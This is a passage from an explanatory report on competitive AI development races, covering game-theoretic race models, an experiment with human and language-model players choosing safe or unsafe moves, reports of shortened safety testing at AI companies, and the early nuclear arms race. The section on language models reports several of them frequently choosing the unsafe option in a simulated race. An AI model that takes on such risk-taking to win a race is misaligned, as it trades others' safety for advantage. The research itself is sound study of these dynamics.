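| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three, common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in this table is the single research share that would maximize the companies' own combined payoff. It almost stops capability research, but the stock of compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually gets the companies to the end of the period.

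The figures in the top row of the table are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and adjusted the strength of the contest in the model to match. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, which depends on these inputs. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller improvement.

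The gap is large because delay must reduce the hazard far more to be worthwhile for a racing company than under a common rule. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard, summed over the whole takeoff period, by at least 0.0025. A racing company requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 is due to ordinary impatience, 0.005 to the company bearing only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 to the fact that a month's delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

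The contest and the shared danger also reinforce each other, so the order of removal matters a great deal. When a company bears only a third of the danger, every advantage of speed, including the prize, counts three times as much relative to that danger. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, most of the way to the 6% under the common rule. If each company first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%. Removing the contest then cuts it to 6%, which is only 39% of the total reduction. At the 25% level of risk, removing the contest second accounts for only 20% of the reduction.

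Additional safety work reduces risk much less without a limit on speed. If all three companies put 25% of their compute into safety, they respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule, the risk is 4.1%. For this reason, Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls but not speed, to slow the race.

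### Why slowing down alone achieves little

One company can't achieve much of this by itself. If a single company in Gan's model cuts its research share to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve. If the prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one company would lead its rivals to speed up. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

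The same model gives an unexpected argument for open source. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, the contest between them disappears. Each company's research also advances all three companies equally, so the danger it adds is proportional to the time it saves. This removes both reasons for excessive speed, so the companies choose the pace that the common rule would set, even without the rule.

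The model's result supports full and immediate sharing among all serious competitors, which is far more than releasing an occasional open model. Real publication falls short of this. A company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and a company that holds some research back has a private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can use whatever a company publishes. Because the catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, the model is also little help in judging the risk that criminals or hostile states might misuse the findings.

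Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that split a fixed pool of resources instead of each bringing its own compute. In their model, AGI always comes sooner when every firm has more to spend. Whether this makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number at which getting AGI stops being worthwhile. Limits on resources could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. Mergers, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer that enters the race can also help in some conditions.

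### The "suicide region"

A greater danger encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two states that are each about to deploy AGI. With probability *π*, the AI works and is worth *V*. The state that deployed it pays a cost *I* and gives the other state a share *S* of the value. If the AI fails, each state loses *D*.

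A state would rather deploy than let its rival deploy when *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). The cost of disaster, *D*, cancels out of this threshold. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). When *V* is between these two thresholds, which the paper calls the "suicide region", a state deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

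Suppose deploying lowers a state's payoff by 1, the AI has a 50% chance of working, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 10 and the loser gets no share. The suicide region then covers AI values from 2 to 12. If the AI is worth 5, deploying first gives an average payoff of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5, while letting the rival deploy gives −5. If a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 100 instead, the region runs from 2 to 102.

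A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to go first. If it gives its own AI a 60% chance of working and its rival's 50%, it believes that deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. If a disaster means a loss of 10 points, this reduction is worth 1 point. That is enough to offset everything the state loses by deploying, so it would go first even if the prize were worth nothing. In this model, the developers most afraid of a disaster can be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

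The paper offers two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the numerical example, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 45% of the AI's value. The second is to make the state that causes a disaster pay a private penalty of twice *D*. Nobody could collect the penalty after a disaster that ended civilisation, but the paper argues that it would still deter a developer, because the developer can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

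This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If neither state deployed, each would get 0 in the example, which is better than −3.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts its result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. The two models therefore differ largely in whether a developer can still expect its rival to hold back.

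### What the results depend on

In these models, one developer can do little by slowing down while the others race, and where the number of competitors varies, danger mostly rises with it. The models differ on whether voluntary restraint can last. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because each firm watches the other and responds. In Gan's model, companies choose a research share once and keep it, so nobody can punish a company that breaks a pledge. Gan acknowledges that letting them respond could change the results. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. With several, it may be harder to tell who broke an agreement, and one reckless firm may be enough to restart the race.

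Delay also has to make AI safer. Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold rises regardless of what the firms do. In Gan's model, if time and safety research added no knowledge, even companies under a common rule would have no reason to slow down, because delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems. A pause therefore does more good if researchers have safety problems they can solve during it.

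Finally, all of these models give the leading company some advantage. Askell and colleagues warned that this might not hold in AI, since companies that enter later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the better choice whatever a rival does. It argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

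## Does competition make people and companies less careful in practice?

The race models predict what rational developers would do given certain payoffs. Economists were running experiments on how people actually behave in contests long before AI races became a concern. In these experiments, people often take more risk when it improves their rank, when they are unlikely to win, or when the winner takes nearly everything. The effect also depends on the contest's rules and on how players did in earlier contests.

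Few of these contests resemble a technology race, in which each risky step brings a player closer to winning and also adds to the danger. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed one with both features for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### A race between two players

They recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned the player a small amount:

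| Player's earnings in a round | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. After each round, each player could see the other's choices, earnings, risk and progress.

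A winner who had played Unsafe could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings. Players who lost the race faced no such risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe.

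One reason the maximum risk mattered so little may be that, under these rules, it barely changes the expected payoff from a single unsafe move. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and both players always play Safe. Each earns 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, or 59 in total. If one of them plays Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, that player wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units, at only a ninth of the maximum risk. After allowing for that risk, the expected payoff is 103 units when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%.

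The researchers later added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which played Unsafe 64% of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more often than either of the other groups. But the new group also had a different mix of nationalities, and the difference in Unsafe play was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

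Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The regressions estimate how much each factor changes the odds of playing Unsafe (the probability of playing Unsafe divided by the probability of playing Safe).

| Regression | Change in odds if the rival just played Unsafe | Change in odds for each step behind |
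|---|---|---|
| Main, with the player's first choice included | × 1.83 (*p* = 0.002) | × 1.34 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Main, without the player's first choice | × 1.90 (*p* = 0.001) | × 1.27 (*p* = 0.113) |
| Preregistered model | × 1.33 (*p* = 0.057) | × 1.33 (*p* = 0.064) |

*p* is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. All the figures are for players who had just played Safe, and those in the last column also assume that the rival had just played Safe.

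The main regressions give clear evidence that players copied their rivals' unsafe choices. The coefficient in the top row is 0.607, an odds ratio of e^0.607, or 1.83. A player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have about a 65% chance after the rival played Unsafe.

The effect is smaller and just misses significance in the preregistered model, which allows each pair to have its own usual level of Unsafe play. The weaker result could mean that pairs settled into risky or careful habits early and copied each other less from one round to the next.

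The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. The effect is statistically significant in only one of the three regressions, and only barely. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the main regressions show the opposite pattern, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. Simpler regressions that use one estimate for all players also show the opposite pattern, though not significantly. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so many of the leaders had been taking risks all along. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of habit.

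Players tended to respond to a rival's unsafe moves and may also have taken more risk when behind. This is a narrower conclusion than the claim in the paper's title that falling behind "drives" unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as causes, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race. Trailing players also had little to lose, because only winners could suffer a setback, whereas a struggling AI company can still cause an accident.

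The experiment also can't show whether competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival. Unsafe paid more than Safe in every round, so participants might have chosen it often even without a rival. To test the race models more directly, researchers could compare participants with and without rivals, or vary the size of the prize. They could also let one player's carelessness harm others, which was impossible here.

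Fernández Domingos and Han tried to explain the results with a model in which successful strategies spread. Its players either always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or open with one of the two and then copy their rival. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the model in *Humans Are More Diverse*. When players strongly favour whatever earns more, the model predicts that they play Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People actually played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those risk levels.

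In the version of the model that fits the data best, earnings hardly affect whether players switch strategies. A player who compares their own strategy with one that earns 10 units more switches to it with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the rewards of the race explain how people played.

### Language models in the same race

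Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models as players. They ran 30 races between two copies of each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with the human players' first five.

The models differed greatly. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people. Each model's play also varied less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns, and human players used all 11 while Claude Opus 5 used only two.

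A model could also match the human average but behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human rate, but more than half of its games fitted none of the 11 patterns. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next move, but among the models this was clearly true only of Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 behaved more as the researchers had originally expected people to, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

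When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, the models' share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, as measured by the gambles, had almost no relation to how they played.

In additional races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, without the steady rise that most race models would suggest. But the payoffs changed with the number of players, so the races weren't a clean test of whether having more players makes a race more dangerous.

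It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and don't treat language models as substitutes for human participants.

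### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Evidence about real companies comes mostly from journalists and former employees. Companies seldom publish the information needed to show that competition made them less careful: how long they had planned to test a model, what testing they left out, and whether a rival's launch changed the plan.

The most detailed case is from April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a *Financial Times* report that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days to examine o3, a newer and more capable model. People involved said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester said of the more powerful models, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

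OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could explain part of the reduction, since a shorter test isn't necessarily worse, but it doesn't explain why some tests were missing.

OpenAI had promised tests in which experts train a model further to find out how much it could help someone misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini included a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Testers also examined unfinished versions of models, called "checkpoints". A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

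The case is good evidence that OpenAI reduced its testing. The evidence that competition caused the reduction is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources describing the company's motives.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, cites an earlier report, from the *Washington Post* in July 2024, that OpenAI "pressured" its safety team to "speed through" tests to meet a launch date. The proposal presents this as the kind of corner-cutting that competition rewards. But companies set launch dates for many reasons, including publicity and plans already made with customers, so this report doesn't show that competition caused the deadline either.

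*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law paper, cites a May 2025 CNBC report for cases in which safety evaluations came only after a model's release, and concludes that competition is driving "a race to the bottom". An evaluation after release can still lead a company to add safeguards, but it can't warn people before they start using the model. Competition could explain the late evaluations, but so could poor planning or the low priority a company gives to publishing them.

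In another case, according to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's release of a Grok model "utterly reckless" because it came with no public system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether the document existed. Its absence doesn't show that xAI skipped the tests or was hurrying to beat a rival.

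The same article describes an account by former OpenAI engineer Calvin French-Owen that suggests another reason for missing reports. He wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety but that the company didn't publish most of their work. He also described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic, and said OpenAI had tripled its staff to more than 3,000 in a year. Rapid growth can disrupt safety work even without pressure from a rival, although companies may grow quickly because they are racing.

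Competition may also have shortened a government review. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The period was down from 90 days, and participation is voluntary, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The article links the order to a wish not to slow American companies while Chinese rivals release cheap models that anyone can download. This is the outlet's interpretation, not a reason stated in the order.

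NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts 16 models from 10 Chinese companies in September 2026, and at least 10 to 12 new or updated models from the large American developers. These numbers show that developers had little time between releases, but they don't measure how much testing each model received. Many of the models were variants of existing ones, and variants may need less testing than a new flagship.

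The financial reasons to hurry are easier to document. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, which draws on Reuters, describes Anthropic's preparations for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and OpenAI's need for money to pay for compute. Each new capability can help a company justify its next round of funding, so a company that slows down first could lose funding, as in the race models. This evidence doesn't show that financial pressure led a particular company to remove a particular test.

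### When companies hold back

Developers have also delayed or restricted models for safety reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only approved security partners access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber and restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of biological risks. According to KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public several months later.

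These decisions show that competition doesn't always lead companies to release a model as soon as they can. They are still consistent with the race models, in which a developer with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. A company also loses less business by limiting access than by delaying a release entirely. R&D World reports that about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, used Mythos while the public couldn't, so Anthropic could keep working with important customers.

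A company may also lose little by delaying a product that isn't good enough to sell. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over safety concerns. KBC calls the decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a new release over safety, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the model wouldn't have been good for users. The clearest evidence of caution would be a company holding back a profitable model that looks safe when a rival is about to overtake it, but none of these cases clearly fits that description.

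Competitors might copy each other's caution as well as their risk-taking. Players in the experiment were less likely to play Unsafe after their rival made a safe move. The blogger thezvi made a similar argument about companies in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, saying that OpenAI's decision gave Anthropic room to hold back its own most capable models until the end of 2026, unless a competitor caught up. This was a suggestion for Anthropic, not a report of what it did.

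### Can companies race to the top?

Some developers argue that companies also compete to be safer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". He means that a company can show that a responsible practice is workable, which then puts pressure on its rivals to adopt it. He does not use the term for building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

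Amodei's main example is hiring. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice there, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost every time, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates had told them this. He describes a similar effect, in some cases, among customers and in the media. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry.

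Competition for staff could plausibly make companies more careful, because skilled researchers are scarce and can choose where to work. If enough of them prefer a careful employer, safety helps a company compete. A company then gains less by being careless, which moves the payoffs towards those of a stag hunt.

But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company. Amodei doesn't name the practice, the companies that adopted it or how long they kept it, so outsiders can't check how strong the effect is. Companies might also have adopted the practice because of new laws or public pressure.

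Recruits can reward companies only for the safety practices they can see. A candidate can find out whether a company has published a safety policy but may not learn how many days it spent testing its last model. Pressure from recruits may therefore spread published policies more easily than thorough testing, and companies could keep the policies while cutting the testing.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. He also acknowledges a conflict in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of racing irresponsibly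 towards AI that can improve itself, according to Reporter.gr.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, raised a different objection in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many people in these companies sincerely hold their views on safety, but that commercial interests also play a role. Cheaper models, many of them Chinese, threaten the large American developers. A September 2026 report by Mozilla put the leading American models just over four months ahead of models that anyone can download. Safety rules that burden cheaper rivals would protect the leaders' profits. A company can be sincere about safety and still prefer the rules that suit it best, so its support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule works.

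### How experts judge the evidence

Many experts regard competition as a serious danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, asking them to rate the expected severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. They answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. "Competitive dynamics", meaning companies or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest score, 3.49.

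On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical safety measures, the estimate fell to between 5% and 10%. The survey measured experts' beliefs rather than companies' behavior, and many of the experts may have relied on the same models and news reports.

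Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Countries may face the same choice, especially if they think other countries aren't taking similar precautions. Bengio and colleagues were describing incentives, and didn't claim to have measured how much competition had reduced companies' testing.

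They were just as cautious about whether competition was producing a race to the top. Several leading developers had voluntarily adopted common safety measures, as they would in such a race, but there was limited evidence that these measures work in the long term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which cites Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, likewise argues that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety, so researchers have to show the effect separately in each setting.

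Most of the missing evidence on whether competition makes AI companies less careful is in the companies' own records, which they have little reason to publish. With those records, a researcher could compare the testing time a developer planned for each model with the time it allowed, and check whether the gap grew when a rival was about to launch.

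## How did the nuclear arms race start, and what restrained it?

American leaders were often badly wrong about what their nuclear rivals were doing, as historians can now confirm. When the race began, the country they were racing against was hardly competing.

### Racing a rival who wasn't close

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with Britain as a junior partner. Scientists in Germany had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and refugee physicists in Britain and America feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable because Germany had excellent physicists and the Allies knew little about their work. But in 1942 the German army decided against building a bomb on an industrial scale. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of early attempts to control nuclear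 weapons, found that the German programme didn't get far.

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he recalls his shock in March 1944 when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviet Union was then an American ally and was losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany.

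By the end of 1944 Rotblat knew that Germany had abandoned its bomb, and he asked to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb. Intelligence officers accused him in a dossier of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, but the intelligence chief still told him not to discuss his reason for leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary in *Science*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

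Rotblat's colleagues gave several reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most of them were content to let others decide how to use their work.

This is one man's account of other people's motives, written four decades later. Groves's testimony supports part of it, since he said under oath in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after taking charge. The dates also fit. The German threat had been enough to start the project, but work continued after Germany surrendered, ten weeks before the first bomb test.

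### Misjudging the gap

In September 1944 two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the American government that other countries could catch up within four years. Most officials expected the lead to last much longer. They thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and couldn't work on all the parts of a bomb at once. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

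Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this overconfidence made American officials less worried about an arms race and therefore less interested in preventing one. The overconfidence made an agreement less likely, but it may also have helped prevent a war. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten it with war. Credible news of Soviet progress might have strengthened their case.

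Ten years later the United States made the opposite mistake and overestimated Soviet missile forces. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence forecast in 1958 that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap".

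In August 1960 the first successful American spy satellite returned its film. As the photographs accumulated, analysts searched the places where missiles could be, mainly along railway lines, and found almost none. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. By September it was 10 to 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour.

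The United States had begun its build-up in response to Soviet weapons that didn't exist, but it continued after the photographs ended the scare and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 it announced its superiority, so Khrushchev knew his bluff had failed. A year later he put medium-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

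### The security dilemma

A state that arms only to defend itself can still frighten its neighbour. If the neighbour arms in response, both spend more without becoming safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike. If defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

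No state could reliably stop a nuclear attack, so each relied on being able to retaliate after one. Missile submarines hidden at sea serve this purpose well, and both sides can have them without either losing its ability to retaliate. Missiles accurate enough to destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos are more threatening, because they give an advantage to the side that fires first. Even a missile shield can look aggressive. It might fail against a full attack but stop the few missiles a rival had left after being hit, so a state with a shield might be tempted to strike first.

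### Richardson's equations

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson had already described how rivals react to each other's weapons. In his model, *x* and *y* are the two states' stocks of arms, and their rates of change are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* are each state's response to its rival's weapons, and *ax* and *by* are the drag from the cost of each state's own weapons. The constants *g* and *h* stand for grievances, or reasons to arm that don't depend on the rival's arsenal. The arsenals level off if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning the drag outweighs the response. If *kl* is greater and the grievances are positive, the arsenals grow without limit.

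Suppose two identical states start with no weapons, and grievances alone would lead each to add 10 a year. In the stable race, each state also adds 0.2 weapons a year for every weapon its rival has and gives up 0.4 for every weapon of its own. When both have *x* weapons, each arsenal changes by 10 + 0.2*x* − 0.4*x* = 10 − 0.2*x* a year, so growth stops at 50. In the unstable race, each state adds 0.4 for every weapon its rival has and gives up only 0.2 for every weapon of its own. Each arsenal then grows by 10 + 0.2*x* a year, so it grows faster as *x* increases.

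| Weapons held by each state | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable race | 10 | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| Unstable race | 10 | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

The unstable race can also reverse. If the grievances turn into goodwill, so that *g* and *h* are −10, the yearly change is 0.2*x* − 10, which is zero at 50 weapons. Two states with 60 weapons each will keep building, but two states with 40 each will disarm completely within nine years. A modest joint cut that takes both states below 50 can therefore turn a race into disarmament, much as a small rise in trust can change the outcome of a stag hunt.

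Richardson's model fitted military spending before the First World War fairly well, but it fits the Cold War less well. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet stockpile kept growing, to about 40,000 in 1986. Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built weapons whether America built or cut. Armed services and weapons industries had their own reasons to want more weapons. States also respond to the arsenal they think a rival has. During the missile gap scare, American planners used a forecast of Soviet missile numbers that was about a hundred times too high.

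### Stockpiles then and now

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959 (Zaidi and Dafoe). The total passed 70,000 in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 12,187 by the start of 2026 (L'Orient Today, *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*, 2026). The United States and Russia own about 86% of the world's nuclear weapons, according to estimates in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

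That total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armaments, counts 9,745 warheads in military stockpiles, 4,012 of them on missiles or at bomber bases. The world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, and SIPRI expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

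The first attempt to stop the race came before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its main scientific adviser, proposed a United Nations Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The committee thought inspection alone wouldn't work, because an inspector would have to judge whether a national plant had a peaceful purpose. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any national one would break the rules, whatever its purpose.

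The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the agreement collapsed and each country seized the plants on its soil, no country would have a large advantage. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee relied on openness and cooperation, not immediate punishment.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal and changed it. He wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. His version also left mining to private companies and began with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, which would have required the destruction of every atomic bomb within three months and left each country to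 punish violations under its own laws. In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat it.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for any of several reasons. One was the order of its steps, which had the Soviet Union revealing its uranium and laboratories early while the United States kept making bombs until near the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviets had only two cards to play, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The Americans found the reverse order, as in the Gromyko Plan, just as unacceptable.

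Inspection posed an even harder problem. To be sure the Soviet Union had no secret bomb programme, inspectors would have needed access to much of the country. They would also have learned where to aim an attack, and Stalin feared that foreign visitors might destabilise his regime. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any arrangement that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

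Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to get past these problems. American officials valued the bomb as a counterweight to the large Soviet army, and by mid-1946 they were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had been committed to building his own bomb since August 1945 and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race. Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

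Baruch also spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which hardly mattered because if a major power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules. But better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior role or two sides of roughly equal strength. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

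### What the treaties limited

Later agreements were much less ambitious. They left each country its weapons and limited one kind of test, missile or warhead at a time.

| Treaty | What it limited | Main ways of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Seismographs, air samples, satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | No nuclear weapons for members other than five recognised nuclear states | International audits and inspections |
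| SALT I (1972) | A freeze on long-range missile launchers and limits on missile defences | Satellites |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, monitors at factories |
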